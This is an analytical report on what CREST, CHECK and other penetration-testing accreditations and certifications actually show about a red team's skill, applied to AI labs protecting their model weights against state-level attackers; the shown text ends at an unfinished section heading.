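# What CREST, CHECK and other tester accreditations show about red-team skill

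## The credentials, and the attacker they are measured against

Organisations pay outside companies to break into their computer systems so that they can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them. Both the testing companies and their individual testers can earn credentials. Two of the best known come from Britain. CREST is a not-for-profit membership body for the security industry, with member companies in dozens of countries. CHECK is a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their systems. Companies, government departments and financial regulators rely on these credentials when they decide who may test a sensitive system.

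Suppose an AI lab announces that a CREST-accredited firm has tested its security and that the test went well. The lab's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are among its most valuable possessions, because a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the lab's restrictions. A reader may fear that a foreign intelligence service will try to steal the weights. The announcement alone shows only that a company that once passed a review of its processes, staff and records did some testing. The reader still doesn't know what kind of test the lab bought, who carried it out, or what sort of attacker the testers were imitating.

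### Three ways to attack a small bank

CREST (2022) concedes that definitions and expectations of a penetration test have long been inconsistent, and attributes this to the range of things tested, from mobile phones to aircraft carriers. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016), which draws on interviews with 54 testers, clients and officials of coordinating bodies, describes a long-running dispute over how much human work must be added to an automated scan for known flaws before it counts as a penetration test. *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards*, Lancaster University's announcement of the same research, reports that some testers complained of competitors selling mere vulnerability assessments as penetration tests.

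A hypothetical small bank helps distinguish the terms. It has a website where customers log in, an office network, and a system that sends out payments.

A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined system, usually within days or weeks. For example, a bank gives two testers the address of its website, a pair of dummy customer accounts and ten working days. Its technical staff know that the testers are there. The testers discover that changing a number in the web address lets one customer read another's statements. They report the flaw, suggest a fix and leave. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* compares the exercise to a medical check-up, which is about right because the aim is to find what is wrong with the system.

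A *red team* imitates a particular kind of attacker, pursuing an objective while trying to avoid detection. This time the bank's directors set a goal, such as reaching the screen from which staff release large payments, and they don't warn the security department. The team sends a clerk a false invoice, takes over the clerk's laptop and moves on slowly to avoid raising an alarm. It ignores the flaw on the website unless that leads to the payments. BSI's *Attack Simulation and Penetration Testing* (2019), a datasheet from the British standards company, draws the same contrast. It describes the target as the whole organisation, including its people and procedures as well as its machines, and says the exercise also measures how well the defenders respond, since they usually don't know about it.

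A *threat-led penetration test* is a red-team exercise on live systems whose scenarios come from intelligence about likely attackers. For a test of a bank, for example, analysts might first study who robs banks of its size and report that one gang has lately been getting in through a supplier of accounting software. The red team then enters by the same route, using the gang's methods, and works on the real payments system. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act now defines this kind of test for financial firms. The name is unfortunate. Deloitte's *Is threat-led penetration testing the new penetration testing* notes that the exercise has little in common with an ordinary penetration test.

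The difference matters when someone reports a good result. The bank's website can pass a penetration test even if any clerk's stolen password would open the payments system. Similarly, an AI lab may have had its customer-facing service tested thoroughly while nobody tried to reach the servers that hold the weights.

Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST has opened an accreditation for firms that assess generative AI systems. It concerns a firm's ability to test AI in its clients' environments. An AI lab could commission excellent work from such a firm on how its model behaves and still learn nothing about whether an intruder could steal the model.

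### What "accredited" can refer to

People in the trade use "accredited" for at least three different things, and the word is worth unpicking wherever it turns up.

People earn *certifications*, usually by examination, and companies earn *accreditations* through a review of their processes, staff and records. CREST grants both, and reports more than 370 accredited companies and thousands of certified people. Its certifications for red-team work are the CREST Certified Red Team Specialist (CCRTS), formerly the Certified Simulated Attack Specialist (CCSAS), and the CREST Certified Simulated Attack Manager (CCSAM), for those who run red-team exercises.

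When Knowles and colleagues did their interviews, certified testers could work for unaccredited companies, and accredited companies could employ testers who held no certificate. A firm's accreditation is therefore weak evidence about the two or three testers it sends.

Another kind of credential is *permission*, where a regulator or a government decides who may run a given kind of test on the systems it oversees. The British government's *IT Health Check (ITHC) supporting guidance* tells central government bodies to choose a testing partner from the CHECK scheme, so a firm outside the scheme won't get the job even if it is just as skilled. Permission usually builds on the other credentials and adds conditions unrelated to hacking ability, such as a security clearance.

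CHECK combines all of this, which is one reason people misread it. The NCSC approves both the company and the individuals, and under its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) only registered individuals may sit on a CHECK test team. A client therefore learns more about the people involved from a CHECK test than from a company's accreditation alone.

Knowles and colleagues ranked the British credentials of their day in five tiers, by how rigorous the testing under each was meant to be. The lowest tier was scans of a client's outward-facing systems, and the second was broader scans. CREST penetration tests came third. CHECK came fourth, largely because it had extra requirements such as clearance, since its testing closely resembled CREST's. The top tier was red-team exercises for critical industries, above all CBEST, the British scheme for testing financial firms. It differed from the others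 mainly in the length of the engagement and the range of things the team was allowed to do. The ranking is useful, but it compares testers only with other testers.

### Why the schemes began

CHECK is the older of the two. According to Intertek NTA's *PSN Code of Connection IT Health Check (ITHC)*, a testing company's page about its own services, that company and three others became the founding members in 1999. Before then, the government's own specialists examined official systems that held sensitive information. Intertek NTA says demand outgrew them, so the government turned to industry for more testers it could trust with its secrets. NCSC's *CHECK Service Provision Guidelines*, an older rulebook, gives the scheme's objective as improving the health checks that private firms already sold so that they were consistent with government policy. The scheme now serves central government, other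 public bodies and critical national infrastructure, while other organisations can hire any tester they like.

CREST was formed in response to a complaint from the private market that anyone could call himself a penetration tester and buyers had little way of telling a good one from a bad one. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, says in Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews* that the industry was "a bit like the Wild West". Clients did not know whom they were buying from or quite what they were buying, and they had no recourse if things went wrong. Glover also worried that unsupervised testers might bring a client's system down by accident. The interview dates CREST's formation to late 2008, but CREST's *International Vision Regional Focus* and Business Chief's *Who can you trust?* both give 2006, which is probably right. *Who can you trust?* adds that the industry set CREST up with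 government support.

Member companies elect the councils that oversee CREST's regions, so the industry has a large role in governing its own accreditation. A few of Knowles and colleagues' interviewees disliked that lack of independence. Most interviewees thought that CREST and CHECK had done much to raise professional standards in Britain, and there is no reason to doubt it. But the founders were worried about trust, consistency and breakage, so a tester's ability to imitate a hostile intelligence service needs to be measured against a different standard.

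### RAND's scale of attackers

The scale commonly used to grade attacks comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government national-security staff and senior security staff at the leading AI companies, and with their help sorted attacks into five grades of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and extends the scale from model weights to research know-how.

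RAND's OC grades apply to operations, not organisations. A leading state can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserves OC5 for a handful of targets. Each grade covers operations up to roughly the capability it describes.

| Grade | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
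| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of relevant professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
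| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, and state resources |

OC5, the grade that matters most here, covers operations comparable to one by 1,000 people who spend years on a single target, with up to $1 billion for that operation alone. Their experience and expertise are years ahead of anything public, in human intelligence (recruiting or placing people) and physical operations as well as computing. They also have infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades, and advantages such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communication networks.

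To each grade of attacker RAND matched a *security level*, SL1 to SL5, for the defender:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts.
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts.
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the top such institutions.

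RAND describes the lower security levels in terms of what is likely, but SL5, the top level, only in terms of what one could plausibly claim.

RAND based the levels on what attackers can do. It listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and had experts score from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each grade of attacker. It then assigned each defence against a given attack to the lowest level where the matching attacker scored above 1, and made adjustments after further rounds of consultation. This produced a benchmark list of measures for each level. A lab that has installed everything on the list still needs somebody to attack it to find out whether the measures work.

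The scale combines money, headcount, expertise, infrastructure and prior access into one number, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. The experts agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do and much less about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national-security experts added that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on the public record would be too low. The definition of OC5 is therefore rough, though informed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force that includes security engineers from the leading labs, still adopts the same figures as its threat model, with the goal that labs be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

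### "State-grade" and "competent commercial"

In this report, a *state-grade red team* is one that can reproduce what an OC5 attacker could do, in skill, resources and access. This definition is strict. RAND puts the operations of many leading state-sponsored groups at OC4, so a team could match those and still not qualify. A few former intelligence officers would also fall short if they had the skill but lacked the resources and access.

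A *competent commercial* team consists of experienced professionals who work for a client for weeks or months, within a contract and the law. Placing such a team on a scale of attackers requires some judgement. Two testers with a fortnight and a defined target have roughly the means of an OC2 attacker. A strong red team on a long exercise probably comes close to the outside attacker in OC3, which is ten professionals with several months. An OC5 attacker has a hundred times as many people and a thousand times as much money as that OC3 attacker.

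The gap is wider than the budget suggests. RAND points out that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so a single operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer starting from nothing. The experts estimated that eight of the 38 attack methods were likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a commercial team at the OC3 level would have no realistic way to try them.

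RAND defined each attacker grade to include the capacities of the grades below it, so a commercial test provides stronger evidence when the team succeeds than when it fails. If a competent commercial team reaches the weights, that is strong evidence that the lab falls short of SL3, and therefore of SL4 and SL5. If the team spends three months and fails, the lab has some evidence that it meets SL3 and almost none that it meets SL5.

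## Checking a company's accreditation: what CREST verifies

A lab vouching for its testers will usually cite their company's accreditation first, because outsiders can look it up. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) defines an accredited company as one that has passed a CREST audit of its quality processes, data handling procedures and technical methodologies, and has shown that it has skilled and competent consultants. Most of the audit concerns the company's processes and methods rather than its consultants, who matter most to someone judging a red team.

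### How a company gets in

A company first has to meet CREST's general requirements, which are the same whatever service it sells. An older CREST outline of the application covers staff vetting, the use of contractors, quality and information-security policies, contracts and complaint handling. The company then applies separately for each service it wants accredited, such as penetration testing, incident response or threat-led penetration testing.

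CREST's *Membership FAQs* says that the company sends in evidence of how it works, with clients' details removed, and that CREST's accreditation team reviews it within six weeks. A company that fails may resubmit once and may also appeal to a committee whose members it has agreed to. CREST's *The Accreditation Pathway* puts the application fee at £1,200, and successful applicants also pay a joining fee and an annual subscription.

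CREST's older advice to applicants included some concrete requirements. A company failed outright if it had less than £500,000 of professional indemnity insurance, which pays out when bad work costs a client money. Cover between that figure and £2.5 million counted as a minor exception, and an application could have at most three of those. CREST expected companies to screen their staff to BS 7858, a British standard for background checks, but it did not ask for proof of physical security. It asked for a template statement of work rather than one from an actual job, so it could see what a company intended to promise clients but not how the company had performed. The current FAQs encourage companies to show "the practical operation of their activities", which seems more demanding.

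The penetration testing standard has six parts. King describes them in *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard*, written for Sentrium, a member company whose director worked on the standard with CREST. Preparation and scoping cover contracts, non-disclosure agreements and agreeing with the client what the test will include. For the test itself, the company needs a defined methodology and clear procedures for exploiting the flaws it finds. It also needs quality checks on its reports and a system for rating how serious each flaw is. The last two parts cover people (their technical expertise, continued learning and involvement in the wider security community) and tools, which must be current and combined with manual work. In its older advice, CREST said it did not mandate a methodology. Each company wrote its own, and CREST checked that the methodology covered scoping,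 the law, control of the testers and protection of client data.

Threat-led penetration testing has its own standard and its own application. CREST used to call this service STAR intelligence-led penetration testing. CREST's outline of the old application listed "certified individuals" first among the things it reviewed, an item missing from the list for ordinary penetration testing. The old application also covered methodology, the use of threat intelligence, reporting and data storage. *Applications now open for CREST CTI, TISA and TLPT accreditations* (russfaulkner, 2026), a notice on CREST's site, announced in March that companies could apply under a revised and renamed standard.

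The old outline mentions a practical test for only one service, vulnerability assessment, which mostly means scanning systems for known flaws. Applicants had to show CREST that they could use their tools. CREST listed no such test for penetration testing or red-team work, where skill varies far more, and its current account of the process describes a review of documents and evidence. A company can apparently be accredited for either of those services without demonstrating an attack to CREST.

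### Accreditation without certified staff

CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* states that there is "no mandatory requirement for individuals to be CREST qualified" before their company can earn accreditation. CREST instead assesses people on their skills, experience and any qualifications they hold, and tries to make sure the team has enough people with suitable knowledge.

The policy is sensible, since testers can be highly skilled without having sat a CREST examination, but it relies heavily on how CREST judges experience. CREST does this partly through a register of skilled persons, on which a member company must enter everyone who delivers the accredited service. When CREST introduced the register, each person had to supply enough basic information for CREST to issue a personal ID, and would later have to sign a code of conduct. Details of skills, training, examinations and experience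 were optional, so an entry identified a tester but did not necessarily show how good they were.

In practice, a member company has much of the say over which consultants are qualified, although some CREST documents sound stricter. CREST's *Procuring Trusted Cyber Security Services*, a guide for buyers in Australia and New Zealand, says CREST verifies that the people delivering a service have appropriate skills, experience and certifications. The Code of Conduct tells members to use consultants with "the appropriate certification(s)", but it also defines a consultant as someone whom the member company deems appropriately qualified. CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2024) adds that this person may or may not hold a CREST certificate. Some schemes, including those for testing banks, remove the company's discretion by requiring particular certificates.

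### Renewal, the code and complaints

Membership lasts twelve months. To renew, a company pays its subscription and confirms that it still complies, and CREST reassesses members periodically. An older CREST web page, *Company Complaints Handing Process*, required members to resubmit their policies every year and reserved CREST's right to a full reassessment every three years, but did not commit CREST to carrying one out.

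In its Code of Conduct, CREST sets out how members should behave but accepts no responsibility for how well they test or for the accuracy of what companies claim in their applications. It "does not underwrite the result" of members' services. CREST can suspend or expel members that break the Code, and it can bar their staff from its examinations.

A dissatisfied client should first try to settle the complaint with the testing company. If that fails, CREST's head of governance and legal investigates once the company has agreed to the procedure. The chief executive oversees the investigation. CREST sends the company its initial view, the company replies, and the two agree on actions with dates. CREST may also bring in outside experts. It expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks and keeps the details confidential, though it may tell "appropriate third parties" if it suspends or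 expels a member. An expelled company can appeal to CREST's International Council.

CREST's complaints procedure works better against broken commitments than against weak testing. CREST compares what the company did with the Code and with the procedures in the company's own application, so a team that followed its procedures but missed an obvious way in may be found to have done little wrong. Only clients, potential clients and CREST itself can start a complaint. This excludes outsiders who worry that an AI lab's test was too gentle, and the lab has no reason to complain if the test gave it a clean report.

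CREST also depends on fees from the companies it assesses. CREST's *Conflict of Interest & Impartiality Policy* (2025) lists an accreditation body's source of revenue as a possible threat to its impartiality, and commits senior managers to reviewing such threats. The Code forbids members from publishing anything derogatory about CREST, so their praise is somewhat weaker evidence.

The requirements sort roughly as follows.

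| Concern | What CREST looks for |
|---|---|
| Skill | Staff with suitable knowledge and experience; continued learning; current tools combined with manual work; procedures for exploiting flaws |
| Conduct | Background checks; work that stays within the law and the agreed scope; declared conflicts of interest; a complaints procedure |
| Data handling | Secure storage, transmission and destruction of client information |
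| Insurance | Professional indemnity cover, with a floor of £500,000 in the older advice |
| Consistency | A written methodology; documented scoping; quality checks on reports; a fixed way to rate flaws |

The skill requirements set a minimum, and accreditation doesn't distinguish a company that barely meets it from one that far exceeds it. CREST once planned tiers of accreditation and gathered data on members' skills to help design them. The current tiers in CREST's *About Membership* are Access, Connect and Enterprise. They reflect things like how many offices a company has and how many services it sells, and each company chooses its own tier. An Enterprise member is probably large, but its tier doesn't show how good it is at red teaming.

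### The AI module of July 2026

CREST began accepting applications for its first AI accreditation on 28 July 2026. In CREST's announcement, Simpson (2026) describes two additions to the standards. The general company requirements now have a part on responsible AI use, which covers governance, oversight and transparency, and the penetration testing standard has an annex for companies that use AI in their tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* notes that the module is optional and not required for ordinary membership.

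The module assesses how a company governs its use of AI, not how well it attacks. CREST summarises the annex as assurance that testers use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". A company should therefore pass or fail on how carefully it supervises its AI tool, however good or mediocre the tool is. Supervision is worth checking because an uncontrolled AI agent could do real damage on a client's live network. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* listed ten accredited companies in September. They have shown that they handle AI responsibly, but not that AI has made them better attackers.

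The accreditation for testing AI systems, which followed in August, comes closer to measuring skill. According to Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, CREST assesses the provider's technical expertise, its practitioners' competence and its methods, and the provider must hold the penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, names the first four companies to earn it. The accreditation covers tests of the whole system around a model, including prompts, data sources, plugins and the software that connects them.

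When CREST launched the July module, it still described its AI requirements for threat-led penetration testing, the service most relevant to weight theft, as "coming soon". *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports CREST research in which 81% of threat-led testing providers were already using AI beyond experimentation, though they gave it limited autonomy.

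### Checking a claim

Suppose a lab announces that Harbour Security, "a CREST company", has red-teamed the systems that hold the lab's model weights. Harbour is invented, but each problem below could arise under CREST's rules.

The first place to check is CREST's online Marketplace, where buyers can search for accredited members by service and region. Finding Harbour elsewhere on CREST's website does not show that it is accredited, because CREST also lists companies that are still on its Accreditation Pathway. A company gets Pathway status for £250 a year by registering, meeting some basic requirements and signing the Code of Conduct. Within two years it must move to Pathway+, at £1,500 a year, where it rates itself against CREST's standards and attests that the ratings are accurate. CREST does not independently review the ratings. The company then has two more years to become a full member.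 CREST forbids companies at either stage to present themselves as accredited members, but each stage comes with a logo that a hurried reader could easily mistake for a sign of accreditation.

CREST Australia New Zealand is a separate organisation whose formal relationship with CREST ended in April 2019. It has not adopted CREST's accreditation standards, so a Sydney company described as a "CREST member" may never have gone through the review described here.

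The next step is to compare the legal name on the register with the name on the lab's contract. Harbour might be a group whose British company holds the accreditation, while a recently acquired American company signed the contract and did the work. CREST requires a member's procedures to apply to every business entity that claims membership. But a sister company that CREST never reviewed can still benefit from the shared brand if nobody checks which company did the work.

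The most important detail is which service the accreditation covers, and a lab is most likely to offer a penetration testing accreditation as proof of red-team ability. If Harbour holds only that accreditation, CREST has reviewed how it scopes, conducts and reports penetration tests, but has not assessed it for threat-led work. When a member delivers a service outside its accreditation, the Code requires the member to say so in the report, so the report is more useful to request than the press release. CREST's buyers' guide doesn't clearly separate the two accreditations. Under a joint heading for penetration testing and red teaming, it recommends companies with "penetration testing or red team accreditations". Its suggested tender wording is better because it specifies membership "for the relevant services".

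The contract is also worth checking, because the extra obligations on accredited members apply only when it mentions CREST. Members must tell the client in writing when a job falls outside CREST's rules. Harbour could be fully accredited and still not have been bound by those obligations on this job.

The accreditation also has to cover the weeks of the test. Harbour might have joined CREST six months after the test, or let its membership lapse before it, so it is worth asking for a certificate with dates on it. For red-team work, it is also worth asking which version of the standard CREST applied, since applications under the revised one opened only in March 2026.

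The last thing to check is who did the work. On a job under CREST's rules, Harbour must give the lab details of the qualifications held by everyone who scoped, conducted, supported or signed off the test, so the lab should already have them. Harbour may have won its accreditation because of three experienced testers, one of whom has since left, a change Harbour has 30 days to report. The other two may have planned the exercise and signed the report while two contractors did nearly all of the hacking. CREST allows contractors, and if Harbour considers these two suitably qualified, it may have broken no rule. The lab can be asked which of the people on the list did the hacking, and for how many days.

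## Reading a tester's certificate: what the examinations require

A testing company's staff list usually has initials beside the names, such as CRT, CCT, OSCP or CCRTS. A tester may have earned them by answering multiple-choice questions for two hours or by breaking into a practice network while software monitored it for intrusions. Anyone judging a red team needs to know which of these each person did, and when, because CREST has changed its red-team examination a good deal since 2022.

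### CREST's ladder

Six CREST certificates matter here.

| Certificate | Level, according to CREST | Examination | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner Security Analyst (CPSA) | Entry, about 2 years' experience | 2-hour multiple-choice test | 72 of 120 marks |
| Registered Penetration Tester (CRT) | Intermediate, 3 or more years | 2½-hour practical | 60% in infrastructure and 60% in web applications |
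| Certified Tester, Infrastructure (CCT INF) | Advanced, 5 to 6 or more years | 1-hour multiple-choice test, 2-hour written scenario, 3-hour practical | Two-thirds in each |
| Certified Tester, Application (CCT APP) | As for CCT INF | As for CCT INF | Two-thirds in each |
| Certified Red Team Specialist (CCRTS) | Advanced, with experience of leading red-team work | 1-hour multiple-choice test, 2-hour written scenario, 3-hour practical with two scores | Two-thirds in each, except half for tradecraft |
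| Certified Red Team Manager (CCRTM) | Advanced, with experience of managing red-team work | 1-hour multiple-choice test, 2-hour long-form paper, 3-hour written scenario | Two-thirds in each |

CREST recommends the years of experience but does not require them, so they are only a guide to the level. The only formal prerequisite in the table is that CRT candidates must already hold a CPSA, so a tester can sit the CCRTS without having taken any of the other exams.

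The CPSA checks whether someone has learned the basic facts of security testing. One of CREST's sample questions is how many addresses a Class B network contains. Candidates don't attack any systems during the exam, so a CPSA alone is no evidence that its holder can break into one.

CRT candidates attack real machines, though small ones set up to be attacked. In CREST's sample questions, candidates earn two marks for finding the machine called "jaguar" and naming its Windows domain, "bigcats", and five marks for exploiting a machine at a given address and copying a "trophy" value from a file. These are real skills, but candidates already know from the question which machine to attack and that it has a weakness. Finding that out is much of the work in a red-team exercise.

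The two CCT examinations go deeper, one into networks and operating systems and the other into web applications and databases. CREST describes the infrastructure examination as a test of finding known vulnerabilities and of running and interpreting scans with commonly available tools, but the practical sounds harder. According to CREST's *TOP TIPS* (2024), written for CCT candidates, it can involve getting a foothold on one Windows machine, moving to others and gaining more powerful accounts, or escaping from a locked-down desktop. But in the same guidance, CREST explains that it has scaled down the number and complexity of the problems to fit the time, at about one mark a minute, and tells candidates to stop and rethink if guessing a password takes more than a few minutes.

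The CCRTM has replaced the Certified Simulated Attack Manager (CCSAM), which had longer papers and a 70% pass mark, and either set of initials may appear on a list. The CCRTM examination is entirely written. Its syllabus (CREST, 2025) covers planning, law, risk, threat intelligence, emergency stops and the safe design of attack tools. Candidates discuss the benefits and risks of attack techniques but never have to carry one out. A CCRTM holder has shown an understanding of how to run an exercise safely and legally, which matters a great deal on a live system, but may not be a skilled hacker. The *red team manager* examination from the Cyber Scheme, a rival examining body, adds a presentation and an interview, so examiners can ask why a candidate chose one course of action over another.

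### Six hours for the CCRTS

The CCRTS is the CREST certificate most directly related to red-team skill. It has a written and a practical part, each lasting three hours plus reading time, and candidates may take them in either order. CREST's *CCRTS FAQs* lists the price as £800 per part before tax. A pass in one part is valid for 12 months, and the full certificate for three years.

The written part begins with an hour of multiple-choice questions, each with five possible answers. This section is worth 60 marks, and the pass mark is 40. Candidates then spend two hours on a written scenario worth 120 marks, with a pass mark of 80. The questions cover different stages of an exercise, from agreeing its scope and managing its risks to reporting and debriefing the client.

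Candidates receive two scores for the same three-hour practical. CREST calls the first the Red Team Assault Course, which carries 180 marks and has a cut score of 120. The second covers tactics, tradecraft and operational security, and carries 120 marks with a cut score of 60. A candidate who misses any cut score fails that whole part of the examination. Candidates start with a threat-intelligence pack that describes the target, the attacker they are to imitate and the goals of the exercise, and includes data such as the target's domains and users. A real team would spend days or weeks gathering that material or buy it from a specialist.

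CREST builds a fresh copy of the practice network for each candidate. It says that software marks all the answers, which makes sense for the practical, where the candidate reaches some part of the network, finds information available only there, and types it in. In the CCT practicals, which work in a similar way, a mistyped answer scores nothing. The claim can hardly be true of the written scenario, since results take up to 20 days and human assessors mark the equivalent CCT paper.

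Automatic marking is fair in that every candidate faces the same marker, and it leaves little room for candidates to talk their way to a pass. But it records how far they got and very little about how they thought. A candidate who finds an elegant route but runs out of time one step from the end gets no credit for it, while one who reaches the right machine by luck gets full marks, at least for the assault course.

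CREST calculates the tradecraft score from what the network's monitoring detected, so a noisy attack loses marks even when it succeeds. Trying to avoid detection is a large part of what separates a red team from a penetration test, so it is odd that tradecraft has the lowest cut score of the four. CREST may have set it at half because the monitoring is hard to avoid. But CREST doesn't publish how it turns detections into marks, so it is hard to tell how demanding that cut score is. It also describes no human defenders, so candidates probably have to get past software that raises alerts but not an analyst who investigates them.

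### The tools on the desk

CREST supplies two computers for the practical, one running Windows and the other Kali Linux, a free version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. Both have a licensed copy of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that red teams use to control machines they have broken into. The computers also have several free alternatives to Cobalt Strike, programs for taking other software apart, and a compiler for candidates who want to write their own tools. CREST says the computers have everything needed to pass.

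Before the exam, candidates can practise on copies of both computers that are identical except that they lack Cobalt Strike. They can also upload up to 100 megabytes of files, of any type, for use in the exam through CRESTDrive, which CREST (2024) introduced first for the new CCT practicals. CREST advises CCRTS candidates to upload extra modules for the supplied tools and anything they need to get past antivirus software.

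Letting candidates bring prepared tools is a sensible way to examine them, since working red teams also prepare their tools in advance and share them, but it makes a pass harder to interpret. A candidate whose file gets past the antivirus earns the same marks whether they wrote it or copied it from a skilled colleague. If that colleague has since left, the company still has a certified tester but has lost some of the skill that earned the certificate.

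### What the eight syllabus groups ask for

CREST (2024) divides the red-team syllabus into eight groups and shows which exam components test each skill. The components are more useful than the groups for judging a tester, because candidates have to perform some skills in the practical and only answer questions about others.

*Soft skills and assessment management* covers the law, scoping, risk, dealing with clients, social engineering and physical security. Written questions test nearly all of it. A candidate might have to invent a cover story or spot a weak entrance to a building, but never has to talk a receptionist into opening a door. The practical tests only two skills from this group: keeping good records and using threat intelligence to choose a realistic attack.

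*Core technical skills* means working knowledge of networks, encryption, file permissions and scripting, and the ability to map a network and find a route through it. Candidates use all of these in the practical exam. *Reconnaissance*, or learning about the target from outside, is tested mostly in the written exam. Candidates must know how to gather information from websites, social media and code repositories and identify which cloud services a target uses, but the practical exam tests only the use of internet domain records.

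An implant is software that an attacker leaves on a machine to keep control of it. In the *implants* group, candidates write about how they would design one. In the practical, they must choose and use a publicly available implant framework, hide malicious code in ordinary-looking documents, and make the implant survive a restart. The *initial access* group covers ways of getting in, such as deceptive emails, stolen login details, flaws in internet-facing systems and compromised suppliers, any of which can come up in the practical.

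*Lateral movement and privilege escalation* means moving from the first compromised machine to more important ones, and from an ordinary account to a powerful one. Candidates must be able to exploit weaknesses in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts in many corporate networks, and to find and use passwords, files and browser data along the way. The practical covers nearly everything in this group. The exception is cloud directory services, which control who can use what in a cloud and which CREST examines only by multiple choice. An AI lab that keeps its weights in a cloud may depend heavily on these services, so it should not assume that a CCRTS holder has ever attacked one.

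For *evasion*, candidates must get past antivirus, more advanced monitoring software on individual machines, and filters at the edge of the network. They must also imitate a particular attacker's habits, which can mean leaving the traces that attacker would leave so that defenders have a fair chance to spot them. *Egress and command and control* covers communicating with implants and getting data out of the network. Candidates set up a channel through a well-configured firewall, hide it in normal traffic and encrypt it. Disguising where an attack comes from, which matters greatly to a state, is tested only in the written part.

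### What nobody has to do

The syllabus requires knowledge of weaknesses in operating systems, "particularly those for which robust exploit code exists in the public domain". Candidates do not have to discover new ones. Finding an unknown flaw in a hardened product, such as an up-to-date phone or firewall, can take experts months, and they may find nothing, so it is reasonable to leave this out of an exam. But the CCRTS therefore provides no evidence about one of the abilities that most distinguish the best attackers.

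A three-hour examination is also too short to test whether a candidate can stay hidden for long. A candidate whose implant survives a restart has shown that it can last overnight, but not that they could go undetected for six months while the defenders replaced laptops, changed passwords, installed new monitoring and occasionally looked into something odd. That takes patience and planning, while the examination rewards people who work quickly.

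The examinations cover hardware only in their written part, where candidates must know about devices that record keystrokes or give an attacker a hidden network connection. Candidates don't have to build such a device, let alone tamper with a server before it reaches its buyer.

The exam covers insiders only in part. The practical can simulate an insider, or a criminal who sells access to a network, so candidates may have to show what they could do with an employee's access. The syllabus doesn't include finding an employee who might be willing to help and persuading them, which CREST would struggle to test without asking candidates to corrupt someone.

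Each candidate also works alone, whereas members of a real red team divide up the work, argue about the next move and notice when a tired colleague is about to make a mistake. Six CCRTS holders will therefore not necessarily work well as a team.

### The certificate before 2024

For years, candidates had to pass CREST's CCT Infrastructure examination before they could sit this one, then called the CCSAS. CREST's older syllabus called the Infrastructure certificate a "mandatory prerequisite" and treated red-team work as a specialism within infrastructure testing. CREST's *Certified Simulated Attack Specialist & Manager Examinations Notes for Candidates* (2022) set the same rule and also required both certificates of anyone doing red-team work under STAR, CREST's threat-led testing scheme.

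The 2024 syllabus dropped the rule. It says that candidates may benefit from having passed the CCT Infrastructure examination but that this is "not a pre-requisite". CREST's current page for the CCRTS lists no prerequisites.

The practical has also changed. In 2022, candidates brought their own laptops and tools, and handed over the hard disks afterwards for wiping. They also had to bring a working custom implant that could evade typical antivirus software, send files in both directions and log everything it did. CREST's network contained simulated employees who clicked on links and opened attachments. The practical lasted three and a half hours, and candidates needed 140 of the 210 marks to pass.

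Before 2024, someone with the red-team certificate had spent about 15 hours in examinations, nine for CCT Infrastructure and six for the CCSAS. A candidate who takes only the CCRTS today spends six hours.

The new practical is probably the better test of red-team work, but the old arrangement gave better evidence that the tester had a broad grounding and could prepare tools without help. The older syllabus still included attacks on Flash and Silverlight, browser add-ons that almost nobody uses now, and on Microsoft Office from 2003 onwards. The current one covers cloud services and modern monitoring software. Candidates for the old practical were warned to expect basic antivirus and intrusion detection, but the marking scheme had no separate score for staying hidden.

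When CREST published the new syllabus in June 2024, its *Exam updates* (2024) told candidates for the existing examination to keep using the old syllabus. Since certificates last three years, some that are valid at the end of 2026 could come from the earlier examination. It is therefore worth checking the date on a certificate and, for a recent CCRTS, asking whether the holder also has a CCT Infrastructure certificate.

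### OffSec's certificates and the CRTO

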